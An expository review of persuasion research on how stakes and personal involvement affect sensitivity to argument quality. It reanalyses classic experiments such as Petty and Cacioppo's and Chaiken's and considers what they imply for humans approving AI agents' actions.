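# Stakes, personal involvement and sensitivity to argument quality in persuasion

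## Two theories of when people weigh arguments

Persuasion research is the branch of social psychology that studies how messages change people's opinions. Its central claim since the late 1970s has been that people weigh the quality of arguments when an issue matters to them, and otherwise rely on cues such as who is speaking or how many reasons a message contains. This claim bears on whether large consequences will lead a person to examine an AI system's justification for an action that the person has to approve.

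Approvals of this kind are already routine in software. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by calling other software. *Laravel AI SDK Ships a Human-in-the-Loop API for Approving Agent Tool Calls* (Van Johnson, 2026) describes how developers using Laravel, a framework for building web applications, can make an agent stop before it issues a refund, deletes a record or sends an email. A reviewer can then approve the action, refuse it with a reason, or change its details, for instance by lowering the refund. The software developer Holloran (2026) writes in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* that every agent framework now ships such a gate, and that whether it protects anyone depends on the approval screen, the policy behind it and what happens when the agent resumes. The protection also depends on how the reviewer reads the request.

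The stakes of a decision are how much good or harm depends on it, whoever is affected. Involvement is a person's motivational state when an issue touches their own goals, values or public image. A clerk who approves a large payment from a stranger's account faces high stakes but may have very little involvement.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers write different versions of a message in favour of a proposal, usually one that participants are inclined to oppose, and randomly choose which version each participant gets. This makes the groups alike on average in everything except the version they received, so any difference in opinion afterwards comes from either the versions or chance.

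Researchers vary argument quality, among other things. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, a study of a proposed graduation examination, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) took strong arguments from a pool that had drawn mainly favourable thoughts in a pretest, and weak ones from a pool that had drawn mainly counterarguments. "Strong" therefore means strong as judged by people like the participants.

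Researchers also vary a peripheral cue, a feature that can sway someone who has not weighed the arguments. In the experiments in Chaiken's *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), the cue was likability. Students read an interview with a university administrator who called undergraduates either responsible and mature or irresponsible and immature. The administrator then argued for an unrelated position, either that people should sleep much less than eight hours or that the university should change to a trimester system.

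Afterwards the participants mark their opinion on a scale, which in Chaiken's study had 15 points from strong agreement to strong disagreement. They then list their thoughts. Chaiken's students had three minutes to write down what they had thought about the administrator's statements, and two raters sorted each thought by its tone and by whether it was about the message or the administrator. A student who wrote that the case for trimesters was illogical had presumably attended to the arguments, while one who wrote "He was very polite" may not have. The raters' counts agreed well, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.88, but such a list includes only what people remember and choose to report.

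These experiments need a cover story, because people who suspect an attempt to persuade them may behave differently. Chaiken told her 207 students that they were taking part in a study of opinions and group discussions, and dropped nine who saw through or doubted the story.

### Interactions and effect sizes

Suppose 100 people read a case for raising their town's bus fares. Half learn that the rise would come next month, and the other half that it would come in ten years. Within each half, 25 people get strong arguments and 25 get weak ones. The table gives invented averages for their agreement on a nine-point scale.

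| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise next month (high involvement) | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Rise in ten years (low involvement) | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The right-hand column shows sensitivity to argument quality, which is how much more people agree when the arguments are strong than when they are weak. Involvement tripled this sensitivity but did not change average agreement, which is 5.5 in both rows. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, and the interaction here is 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 points. The central claim of persuasion research is about this interaction, so an experiment showing only that people prefer strong arguments to weak ones would not test it.

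Points on a nine-point scale mean little beside points on a 15-point scale, so researchers convert them into effect sizes. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their own group's average:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD_{pooled}}$$

If the standard deviation in the bus example is 2.5 points in every group, argument quality has an effect of $d$ = 1.2 under high involvement and 0.4 under low. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the usual labels of small (0.2), medium (0.5) and large (0.8), but warns that they are arbitrary, since a $d$ of 0.1 would be valuable if it meant fewer suicides. He also recommends a more intuitive measure, the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. In the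 bus example, that chance is about 80 per cent under high involvement and 61 per cent under low, where 50 per cent would mean no effect.

For interactions, researchers mostly report partial eta squared. It compares the variation that an effect accounts for with the variation left over among people in the same group:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{effect}}{SS_{effect} + SS_{error}}$$

$SS$ stands for a sum of squared deviations. In the bus example, the leftover variation is 600 and the interaction's share is 25, so partial eta squared is 25/625, or 0.04. For the overall preference for strong arguments, it is 100/700, or 0.14. By the conventional benchmarks of 0.01 for a small effect, 0.06 for a medium one and 0.14 for a large one, the interaction is between small and medium and the overall preference is large. *Competent and compassionate, but not leading*, a 2026 survey of how Germans see nurses,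 repeats these benchmarks but cautions that the measure runs too high. Interactions are also hard to detect. This one would be only just significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and if the invented averages were true, a second experiment of the same size would fail to detect it about half the time.

A study's design also affects the size of the effect it reports. Lakens gives an example with two sets of scores that average 7.7 and 8.7. Partial eta squared is 0.26 if the sets come from different people and 0.71 if the same people gave both, even though the averages differ by one point in each case.

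### The elaboration likelihood model

By the 1970s persuasion researchers had collected a lot of data but agreed on little. Almost every variable they studied increased persuasion in some experiments, reduced it in others and had no effect in the rest. Even attributing a message to an expert sometimes made it less persuasive. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) tried to explain these results with one theory, usually called the ELM.

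They assume that people want to hold correct attitudes (general evaluations of people, things or issues) but cannot or will not put the same work into all of them. This work, called elaboration, is thinking about the arguments in a message and relating them to what one already knows. It can range from none at all to a full examination of every argument. For example, when the Treasury Secretary makes a tax proposal, one citizen goes to the library, consults tax lawyers and recalculates the household's taxes, while another just trusts the Secretary.

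Motivation and ability together determine how much people think about the arguments in a message. Motivation rises with personal relevance, a sense of responsibility and need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Ability depends on knowledge of the subject, the clarity of the message and freedom from distraction. When people have enough of both, their attitudes depend on how good they judge the arguments to be, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. When people lack either, any attitude change comes mostly from cues, through the peripheral route.

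Weighing arguments takes both motivation and ability, so an approver who badly wants to decide correctly but cannot follow the justification has to rely on cues, such as the credibility of the source, much as an indifferent person does. High stakes could make approvers want to understand a technical case without giving them the knowledge to do so.

Elaboration is also narrower than effort. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and relates each question to the material. The other has not studied, and reasons that "a" is seldom the right answer or that "c" has already come up twice. The unprepared student may be thinking hard, but not about the subject. Similarly, an approver who spends ten minutes finding out which company built the AI system has put effort into the decision without elaborating on the case for the action.

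What counts as an argument depends on the reader. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement with a couple riding through the mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. An older smoker who worries about tar reads the list for its content. To a teenage smoker who wants to look tough, the mountains are the relevant information. A teenager who does not smoke may notice only that there are twenty reasons, and then the list works as a cue.

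People can also think hard about arguments in a one-sided way. A couple choosing a mortgage can compare the offers fairly because they do not care which bank has the best one, but parents deciding whether their children are delinquents would much rather reach one answer than the other. Petty and Cacioppo expect attitudes formed by the central route to last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better. Durability matters less for an approval, because it takes effect at once.

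### The heuristic-systematic model

Chaiken developed a similar theory from a different starting point. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, trace it partly to an experiment by Shelley Taylor from the mid-1970s. Taylor showed women pictures of three men and gave some of the women false readings of their bodily reactions, which suggested a strong preference for one of the men. Women who did not expect to meet any of the men rated them in line with the false readings. Those who expected a meeting within a few weeks ignored the readings, looked at the pictures for longer and seem to have judged more critically. Chaiken wondered whether people would also judge persuasive messages more critically when their judgments had consequences.

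In the heuristic-systematic model (HSM), systematic processing means trying to understand and evaluate all the available information. Heuristic processing means using simple rules learned from experience, such as "experts know best", "the majority is usually right" and "longer arguments are stronger". A rule affects a judgement only if it comes to mind and the person thinks it reliable. Using one is often sensible, since experts do tend to be right. But in Chaiken's 1980 view, people who rely on such rules make more errors, accepting some conclusions they would have rejected on inspection and rejecting others they would have accepted.

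Two principles govern the choice between heuristic and systematic processing. Under the least-effort principle, people prefer whatever takes less work. Under the sufficiency principle, they keep working until they are as confident as they want to be, a level that Chaiken and her colleagues call the sufficiency threshold. Systematic processing begins if the available heuristics leave a person below that threshold, and it stops when the person reaches it or runs out of time or capacity.

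For example, suppose an approver wants to be 90 per cent sure before approving the deletion of a batch of records, and the AI system's good track record already makes them 70 per cent sure. They read the justification to close the 20-point gap. If the stakes were higher, they might want to be 95 per cent sure and would read more of it. But if the track record alone made them 97 per cent sure, they would not need to read it at either level of stakes. How much they read depends on the gap between desired confidence, which stakes can raise, and actual confidence, which trust raises. The ELM has no equally direct way of putting stakes and trust on one scale.

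In 1991 Maheswaran and Chaiken tested the sufficiency principle by varying the importance of a task and whether the message fit the accompanying cue. People with an important task processed the message systematically whether or not it fit the cue. People with an unimportant task did so only when the message clashed with the cue, presumably because the clash lowered their confidence. On this evidence, an uninvolved approver would start reading a proposal if it looked odd coming from its source, but would approve a bad proposal that looked normal.

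There is newer but weaker evidence for the threshold itself. In *U.S. consumers’ processing of information about CRISPR-edited pork products*, Gakpo, Gulabrai and colleagues (2026) asked 2,006 Americans how much they needed to know about gene-edited pork, on a slider from 0 to 10. Those who chose higher numbers also reported more systematic processing, with a correlation of 0.43, and the link remained after adjusting for other beliefs and demographic differences. But respondents rated their own processing, using statements such as that they make a strong effort to examine information carefully, and nobody checked how they read. The survey also cannot establish that a higher threshold causes more careful reading, since a general interest in food could produce both answers.

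### Where the two theories part

Chaiken and Ledgerwood, proponents of the rival HSM, say an important difference is that the ELM makes its two routes mutually exclusive, whereas the HSM lets both modes run at once. Petty and Cacioppo's own postulate is milder, stating that cues become "relatively" less important as people scrutinise arguments more. They describe a trade-off along a continuum, with the two routes as its extremes.

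The theories still differ in what they predict for someone who is reading carefully. In the HSM, a cue can add its own effect to that of the arguments (additivity), lose its influence because the arguments contradict it (attenuation), or affect how the person interprets them (bias).

Chaiken and Maheswaran looked for all three in 1994, using a description of a fictitious answering machine, the XT-100. They told some participants that only a few people were being consulted, that each opinion would count heavily and that the machine would go on sale in their area. The other participants were told the opposite. The description supposedly came from either *Consumer Reports*, a respected product-testing magazine, or a promotional pamphlet from the discount chain Kmart, and its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture.

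Participants who thought their opinion unimportant were influenced only by the source, not by the arguments. Those who thought it important followed the arguments when the arguments and the source conflicted. When the two agreed, the source had an effect beyond that of the arguments. When the arguments were ambiguous, these participants had more favourable thoughts about the machine if they believed that *Consumer Reports* had described it.

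The ELM can accommodate part of this. Petty and Cacioppo also allow a variable to tilt people's thoughts in a favourable or unfavourable direction, which covers biased reading. The separate effect of the source among careful readers would be a problem for a theory of mutually exclusive routes, but much less of one for a postulate qualified by the word "relatively". For approvals, the ambiguous case is the worrying one, because a justification that the approver half understands is ambiguous to them. Even if they read it closely, the source's reputation may then shape their thoughts about its merits.

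Motivated people sometimes weigh the cue itself. In a 1998 study, Darke and colleagues told students that 80 per cent of other students in a poll supported, or opposed, a new examination policy, but gave no arguments. Students whom the policy would affect put more trust in a poll of 1,000 than in a poll of ten, while the rest went along with either poll.

Results like that make it harder to distinguish cues from arguments, and some psychologists reject the distinction. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) credited the ELM and the HSM with inspiring most persuasion research, but proposed replacing them with a single process. Linne, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2022) summarise this view in *Sequential information processing in persuasion*. Everything in a message is evidence, and its influence depends on how relevant it seems, how hard it is to process, when it arrives and how much effort the person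 spends. A speaker's expertise is a textbook cue, but if a reader could discover it only by working through a ten-page CV, it would have little influence on someone in a hurry. All three accounts agree that people with more motivation and capacity take in more information, and more complex information.

### From high stakes to real scrutiny

That common ground invites a hopeful argument about AI approvals:

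1. High stakes make the approver involved.
2. Involvement makes people weigh arguments.
3. Weighing arguments separates sound ones from unsound ones.
4. Trust in the source does not pre-empt the weighing.
5. Repetition and tiredness do not remove it.
6. So high-stakes approvals get real scrutiny.

The conclusion depends on all five premises holding for the same approval. If each premise held in eight out of ten approvals, independently of the others, all five would hold in about one in three.

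The claim that involvement makes people weigh arguments, if they are able to, is the only one that comes directly from both theories. Chaiken's 1980 paper gives some support for the step from stakes to involvement. She lists consequences for other people, such as those of jurors' verdicts, among the things that make an accurate opinion seem important. However, the most serious consequence her participants expected was having to take part in a discussion.

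Petty and Cacioppo do not claim that people who weigh arguments will find the sound ones. They write that people who seek the truth impartially may still miss it, and the diligent student in their example can get the answer wrong. The HSM gives a direct reason to suspect that trust reduces scrutiny, since a trusted source can close the confidence gap before any reading starts. On repetition, Petty and Cacioppo cite a remark by Norman Miller and colleagues that it may be irrational to scrutinise all of a day's unwelcome messages, because that would leave no time for anything else. An approver with two hundred queued requests could reasonably think the same.

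## The experiments that varied personal involvement

Some social psychologists once thought that involvement made people harder to persuade, rather than more responsive to reasons. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, a statistical review of the research, trace this older view to Muzafer and Carolyn Sherif, who reasoned that people who care about an issue find more positions on it unacceptable.

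Much of the earlier evidence came from comparing groups that already differed, such as active supporters of a cause and people outside it. Active supporters may also know more and hold more extreme opinions, so involvement may not be what made them resist persuasion. In 1968 Apsler and Sears avoided this problem by randomly choosing which students to tell that a proposed change to university rules would come while they were still enrolled. They told the other students that it would come after they had graduated.

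### Strong arguments gain and weak ones lose

Petty and Cacioppo adapted this device in 1979, varying the place instead of the date. In their first experiment, a speaker proposed new visiting hours for university dormitories, either at the participants' own university or at a little-known college elsewhere. In the second, the proposal was that undergraduates should sit comprehensive examinations, and Petty and Cacioppo also varied whether the arguments were strong or weak.

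Johnson and Eagly report that, in the second experiment, involvement made students agree more with a strong case and less with a weak one. The involved students were those whose own university would introduce the examinations. Their thoughts were also more favourable to the strong case and more unfavourable to the weak one.

So involvement differs from caution. A cautious approver refuses more requests of every kind, while an approver who behaved like these students would refuse more badly argued requests and accept more well argued ones.

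The result also suggested that the Sherifs may have found resistance among involved people because the messages were poor. Johnson and Eagly doubt this because researchers are unlikely to have regularly written poor messages. They think the older experiments aroused a different kind of involvement, tied to people's values.

### Six arguments or two

Chaiken created involvement in her first 1980 experiment by telling students they would return for a second session to give an interviewer their opinions on one topic and then discuss it in a group. A rigged draw assigned each student one of two topics, sleep or the trimester system. Some students then read a message on their assigned topic, and the rest read one on the other topic. The message contained either six arguments or two, and came from either the likable or the unlikable administrator.

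The table gives the average change of opinion towards the message, in points on the 15-point scale.

| | Likable, six arguments | Likable, two arguments | Unlikable, six arguments | Unlikable, two arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to discuss the topic | 2.79 | 2.20 | 3.28 | 0.48 |
| Expected to discuss another topic | 3.16 | 1.98 | 1.41 | 0.95 |

Among students who expected to discuss the topic, six arguments were significantly more persuasive than two, and the administrator's likability made no significant difference. Among the other students, likability had a significant effect and the number of arguments did not. Many readers would take this as proof that involvement changed what persuaded people.

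The evidence is weaker than the separate results for each group suggest, because neither interaction with involvement was significant. The probabilities were 0.24 for the number of arguments and 0.25 for likability, so chance alone would produce differences this large about a quarter of the time. The interaction is the proper test because an effect can be significant in one group and just miss significance in another while hardly differing between them.

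The individual cells also don't all follow the pattern in the averages. When the administrator was likable, four extra arguments added only 0.59 points among the involved students, against 1.18 among the uninvolved ones. The larger average effect under high involvement comes from a single group, the involved students whose opinions barely changed after they got two arguments from an administrator who had insulted undergraduates.

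Chaiken's other measures fit her theory better. The involved students spent longer on the message and remembered more of its arguments (2.40 against 1.98). Their opinion change also correlated more strongly with their favourable thoughts about the message (0.41, against 0.20 among uninvolved students). About ten days later, a caller posing as a campus pollster asked for their opinions again. The change had lasted among the involved students, but it had dropped from 2.59 points to 1.65 among uninvolved students who had read the likable administrator's message.

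The weak interactions may partly reflect weak involvement. Chaiken chose topics that students in a pretest had rated as neither important nor unimportant. Students who expected a discussion rated their wish to be well informed only 0.8 points higher on a 15-point scale than other students did, and the difference fell just short of significance.

Her second experiment varied involvement by changing a date. Eighty students at the University of Toronto read a speech in favour of trimesters, which the university would adopt in either 1981 or 1985. They got either five arguments from an unlikable speaker or one argument from a likable speaker. The interaction was significant this time. Students facing the later date moved 4.68 points for the likable speaker with one argument and 2.18 for the unlikable speaker with five. Students facing the earlier date moved more for the five arguments, by 3.73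 points to 2.78, but that difference was not significant. The evidence is therefore clearer that uninvolved students followed the speaker than that involved students followed the arguments. Because likability and the number of arguments always changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Chaiken asked the students how far they usually agree with people they like. Unexpectedly, among those facing the earlier date, students who had read one argument from a likable speaker gave higher ratings than students who had read five from an unlikable speaker (10.30 against 7.25 on a 15-point scale). Chaiken tentatively suggests that involved readers looked for arguments, found too little to judge by and relied on the speaker instead. If she is right, a one-line justification for a serious action could make a conscientious approver rely more on the AI system's reputation.

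### An exam next year or in ten years

Chaiken had varied the number of arguments, which can work as a cue, so her involved students might simply have preferred the longer list. Petty and Cacioppo tested that possibility in 1984. In their 1981 experiment, Petty and colleagues avoided the problem by always using eight arguments and varying only their quality.

The researchers told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the university was reviewing its academic policies and that the new chancellor wanted recommendations. They asked the students to rate the broadcast quality of policy statements that various people had supposedly recorded for the campus radio station. Each student then sat in a cubicle and listened over headphones to a man arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating.

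The experiment varied three things:

- **Involvement:** the chancellor wanted changes for the following year or for ten years later.
- **Source:** the statement came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, or from a class at a local high school.
- **Argument quality:** the strong version relied on statistics and other data, such as a recovery in test scores at universities that had introduced the exam. The weak version relied on quotations, opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post.

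The same man read every version, and the strong and weak messages were equally long and, in a pretest, equally easy to follow. Afterwards the students rated comprehensive exams on four scales, such as good to bad, and marked how much they agreed with the proposal. Petty and colleagues combined these answers into one standardised score, where zero is roughly the average student's score and one unit is roughly a standard deviation.

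| | Strong, expert source | Strong, non-expert source | Weak, expert source | Weak, non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year (high involvement) | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years (low involvement) | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

To find the effect of argument quality, average over the two sources and subtract weak from strong. Under high involvement this gives

$$\frac{0.64 + 0.61}{2} - \frac{-0.38 - 0.58}{2} = 0.625 + 0.48 \approx 1.11$$

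and under low involvement

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.12}{2} - \frac{0.25 - 0.64}{2} = 0.14 + 0.195 \approx 0.34$$

The effect of the source comes from averaging over argument quality instead. Under high involvement it is

$$\frac{0.64 - 0.38}{2} - \frac{0.61 - 0.58}{2} = 0.13 - 0.015 \approx 0.12$$

and under low involvement

$$\frac{0.40 + 0.25}{2} - \frac{-0.12 - 0.64}{2} = 0.325 + 0.38 \approx 0.71$$

Moving the exam from ten years away to next year therefore roughly tripled sensitivity to argument quality and cut the effect of the source to about a sixth. (These averages treat the eight groups as equal in size. Each had about 18 students.)

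The statistical support is more modest than the ratios suggest. Researchers test an interaction with an $F$ value, which compares the variation that the effect accounts for with the variation among people treated alike. With this many students, $F$ has to exceed about 3.91 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. It was 6.05 for the interaction of involvement with argument quality and 3.92 for the interaction of involvement with the source. A slightly different answer from one student could have made the second result non-significant. The effect sizes, measured as partial eta squared, which is $F/(F+137)$ here, are about 0.04 and 0.03, between small and medium by the usual benchmarks.

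The paper's $F$ of 16.24 for the overall effect of the source also looks like a misprint, since the averages imply about 7. The figures for the two interactions agree reasonably well with the table.

Accounts of the experiment often make the pattern look cleaner than it was. The caption of Macmillan's *Systematic and Heuristic Persuasion*, a textbook figure based on these data, states that strong arguments were no more persuasive than weak ones for unmotivated students. Strong arguments were ahead by 0.34, though this difference was not significant in such a small sample.

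The uninvolved students' sensitivity to argument quality also seems to have depended on the source. Strong arguments beat weak ones by 0.52 when the source was the high-school class, but by only 0.15 when it was the Carnegie Commission. The Commission's name helped weak arguments most, raising their score from −0.64 to 0.25. This was the only significant effect of source between groups with the same involvement and the same arguments. The three-way interaction was not significant, so this pattern is only suggestive. It is still worrying, because an approver with little personal involvement who is dealing with a reputable AI system is in much the same position.

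A further 18 students who rated the exam without hearing any message averaged −0.18. Only the involved students who heard strong arguments were significantly more favourable than that. The involved students who heard weak arguments averaged lower, at −0.38 and −0.58, but not significantly so, which means the weak arguments failed to persuade them but did not reliably turn them against the exam. For students inclined to oppose the proposal, keeping their existing opinion was enough to resist it. An approver who usually says yes could also find a justification unconvincing and keep their existing inclination, but they would still approve.

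The results also don't show that arguments are simply more powerful than sources when people are involved, because the arguments differed more in perceived quality than the sources did in perceived expertise. The students rated the strong arguments 4.4 points better than the weak ones on an 11-point scale, but rated the expert source only 1.1 points more qualified than the high-school class. Argument quality had a larger effect on the source's rated qualifications, 2.7 points. A more impressive source might have kept some influence over the involved students. The interactions are safer evidence because they compare the same sources and arguments at two levels of involvement.

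The "high involvement" condition was only mildly involving. Petty and colleagues asked students to rate, from 1 to 11, how likely the exam was to arrive during their own time at Missouri. Those who had heard about an exam next year averaged 5.5, slightly below the midpoint, and those who had heard about one in ten years averaged 2.7. Encouragingly, even this uncertain prospect tripled the effect of argument quality, and a more certain one might have done more. But the students heard one tape once and had nothing to decide. The exam would also have affected the students themselves, whereas a bad approval may mostly harm other people.

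### Why involvement might make arguments count

Petty and colleagues offer two explanations, the main one being motivation. Having an accurate opinion matters more when an issue will affect one's own life, and an opinion based on a careful look at the arguments is easier to defend. When the consequences are small, people may care more about saving effort or about the impression they make on others.

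The other explanation is that people are better able to evaluate arguments about matters that concern them. They have usually thought about these matters before, so they have more knowledge with which to judge a new argument. A tenant, for example, can judge a claim about rent increases more easily than a homeowner can. In this experiment, however, students were randomly assigned to the next-year or ten-year condition, so the two groups should have known equally much about exams. Petty and colleagues therefore attribute the result mainly to motivation. They leave open the possibility that when people learn a message is relevant to them, they recall knowledge about themselves that helps them work out what the arguments imply.

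Better memory for the arguments does not explain the results. The students had four minutes to write down all the arguments they could remember. They recalled an average of 4.2 of the strong ones and 3.2 of the weak ones, but the involved students recalled no more than the others. Recall was also almost unrelated to agreement, with a correlation of 0.05 for the strong message and −0.09 for the weak one. Petty and colleagues conclude that the results depended on how students evaluated the arguments.

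In Chaiken's first experiment, by contrast, recall and opinion change had a correlation of 0.26 among involved students. But some of her students had read six arguments and others two. Those who read six had more to remember and also changed their opinions more, which could produce a correlation even if remembering the arguments did not change anyone's opinion.

A company might check its approvers by asking them afterwards what a request contained. A good score would show that they had read it, but on the 1981 evidence it would be a poor guide to whether they had judged how good its reasons were.

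### A razor to take home

Unlike the exam study, *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983) gave participants a small choice to make. At the University of Missouri, 160 students looked through a booklet of twelve advertisements at their own pace. The sixth was for Edge, a fictitious brand of disposable razor. Half the students expected to choose a brand of razor afterwards as a free gift and were told that Edge would soon be on sale in their area. The others expected to choose a toothpaste and were told that the company was testing Edge only on the East Coast.

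The strong advertisement had five claims about how well the razor worked, including that its handle was shaped to prevent slipping and that it gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. The five claims in the weak advertisement included that the razor floated in water "with a minimum of rust", came in various colours and had been designed with the bathroom in mind. The endorsers were either a famous golfer and a famous tennis player or ordinary middle-aged people from Bakersfield, California.

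The choice of a razor as the product followed from an earlier failure. In 1980 Petty and Cacioppo had used a shampoo advertisement and varied how attractive its endorsers were, but attractiveness mattered as much to involved readers as to uninvolved ones. They later suspected that the endorsers' good hair had served as evidence about the shampoo. By contrast, most people in a pretest considered an athlete's fame irrelevant to the merits of a razor.

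Students rated Edge from −4 to +4, with these averages:

| | Strong, famous | Strong, ordinary | Weak, famous | Weak, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose a razor | 1.80 | 1.98 | −1.36 | −1.10 |
| Would choose a toothpaste | 1.85 | 0.96 | 1.21 | −0.12 |

Averaged as before, strong arguments had an advantage of 3.12 points among students who expected a razor and 0.86 among those who expected toothpaste. The famous endorsers had an advantage of 1.11 points over the people from Bakersfield in the toothpaste group. In the razor group they did 0.22 points worse, which was not a significant difference.

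The interaction between involvement and argument quality was much clearer than in the exam study ($F$ = 18.47, partial eta squared of about 0.11). The interaction between involvement and the endorsers was about as modest as before ($F$ = 5.94). Unlike in 1981, strong arguments were also significantly more persuasive than weak ones among the uninvolved students, so low involvement reduced sensitivity to argument quality without removing it.

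Expecting a razor lowered the average rating of the weak advertisement by about 1.8 points and raised that of the strong one by about half a point. In the exam study, the larger change was the gain for strong arguments. The razor pattern is more reassuring for human approval of AI actions, because the main purpose of a human check is to stop bad actions. It is unclear why the effect was so much larger in the razor study. The students would soon make a real choice and could reread the page, but the weak claims were also close to absurd. An unsound justification for an AI system's action may be harder to spot.

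A reviewer suggested that the involved students had ignored the endorsers because the task left them no capacity for anything but the arguments. Petty and colleagues replied that students set their own pace, and that the involved students, who expected to receive a razor, recognised and liked the famous athletes endorsing it at least as much as the others did. They had therefore noticed the athletes, but their liking for them did not carry over to the razor.

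This does not mean that involved people disregard sources in general. The experimenters had picked endorsers who were uninformative about razors, so it was sensible to ignore them. An AI system's record of past errors is informative about its next proposal, so a careful approver has reason to consider it.

The razor study's evidence of thinking is also less direct than its results might suggest. Students listed their thoughts about the advertisement only after finishing the whole booklet, and they averaged just over one thought each. Neither involvement nor argument quality affected the lists. The claim that involved students examined the arguments is an inference from their ratings of the razor. The inference is reasonable because the two sets of claims could hardly have had such different effects if these students had ignored their content.

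The students also said how likely they were to buy Edge the next time they needed a razor, which is closer to an approval than a rating is. The endorsers had no significant effect on these answers at either level of involvement. Argument quality again mattered more to the students who expected to choose a razor, but this interaction ($F$ = 4.25) was much weaker than the one for the ratings. The strong advertisement averaged 2.23 and the weak one 1.68, on a scale where 2 meant that the students might or might not buy Edge and 3 meant that they probably would.

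## The number of reasons as a substitute for their quality

Reasons can persuade people who have not weighed them. A reader may infer that the case for a proposal is good because it comes with nine reasons, or just because it comes with a reason at all. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, suggest that people learn the length heuristic, the rule that length implies strength, if the strong arguments they meet tend to be longer and more detailed than the weak ones.

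Judging a case by its number of reasons works only while longer cases are better on average. A person needs time to write nine reasons for an action, and may run out after three if the action is bad. An AI system can produce nine as easily as three for almost any action, so the length of its justification is a much poorer guide to its quality.

Even one empty reason can make people more likely to agree to a request. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), someone asked to go first at a copying machine. For five pages, 93 per cent agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", compared with 94 per cent for a real reason and 60 per cent for no reason. For twenty pages, the empty reason worked no better than none (24 per cent each), while 42 per cent agreed when given a real reason. This was an early hint that an empty reason becomes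 less effective as agreeing becomes more inconvenient, at least when the person who agrees is the one inconvenienced.

### Three arguments or nine

The involved students in Chaiken's first experiment, who were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, may only have counted them. To separate the effect of number from that of quality, Petty and Cacioppo (1984) reused the exam proposal in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*. The exams would again start either the next year or in ten years, but the message now contained three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak.

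Students who thought the exams were ten years away agreed more after reading nine arguments than after three, whatever the arguments' quality. Among students who expected the exams next year, agreement depended on the quality of the arguments, and the number had no reliable effect overall.

That overall result averages two opposite effects, which largely cancelled out. As the Japanese-language summary *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number") points out, involved students found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three, but nine weak arguments less persuasive than three. They seem to have read the extra arguments and found more to object to with each additional weak one.

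Real justifications often mix good and bad reasons. In a pilot study for the same paper, Petty and Cacioppo gave some students three strong arguments, some three weak ones and some all six. Uninvolved students agreed most when given all six. Involved students agreed no more when given all six than when given only the three strong ones.

Adding and averaging give different answers here. Suppose a reader scores each strong argument 8 out of 10 and each weak one 3. Adding the scores gives 24 for the three strong arguments and 33 for all six, so the longer case should be more persuasive. Averaging them gives 8 for the strong arguments and 5.5 for all six, so the weak arguments should make the case less persuasive. The pilot result for involved students lies between these two predictions. Other experimenters got conflicting results when they tested whether adding weak arguments actually reduces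 persuasion, though a later exam study that varied the numbers of strong and weak arguments separately found that weak ones reduced involved readers' agreement.

Padding a justification therefore works only on readers who give it little attention. If approvers are more willing to accept an AI system's requests when the requests include extra, worthless reasons, they are probably not weighing the reasons.

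### Readers who know little about the subject

In the ELM, people need both motivation and ability to weigh arguments, and Wood and colleagues studied ability. In a first session, 120 students at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee had two minutes to list facts they believed about preserving the environment and two more to list things they had done to preserve it. The researchers counted the entries and divided the students into three groups of about 40.

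A week or two later, the students read an interview with a biology graduate student who was not strongly in favour of preservation and gave three arguments. The strong arguments had factual support from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. One strong argument was that environmental rules slow growth and eliminate jobs. The weak arguments relied on authorities such as a friend's father, who was on the board of a car company. One weak argument was that preservation is pointless because a nuclear war will leave no future generations to enjoy it. Each argument had a version of about 160 words and another about half as long, with essentially the same information. In a pretest, students had rated the long and short versions as about equally strong.

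The table gives the average opinion afterwards on a 15-point scale. A higher number means less support for preservation, and so more persuasion. The students' average at the start was 2.18.

| Facts and actions listed | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| More than 6 | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

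The longer versions had an advantage of 1.5 points among the students who listed least and 0.1 points among those who listed most. Strong arguments beat weak ones by 1.1 points among the most knowledgeable students but did 0.8 points worse among the least knowledgeable, although a reversal of that size could easily be chance. The long, weak message was the most persuasive one for students who knew little.

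The evidence for the interactions is weaker than these contrasts suggest, as it was in Chaiken's first experiment. The interaction between knowledge and argument quality just missed significance (p a little under 0.07) and became significant only when Wood and colleagues tested for a steady trend across the three groups. The interaction between knowledge and length was not significant on either test. So the evidence that knowledgeable people respond more to argument quality is stronger than the evidence that people who know little respond more to length.

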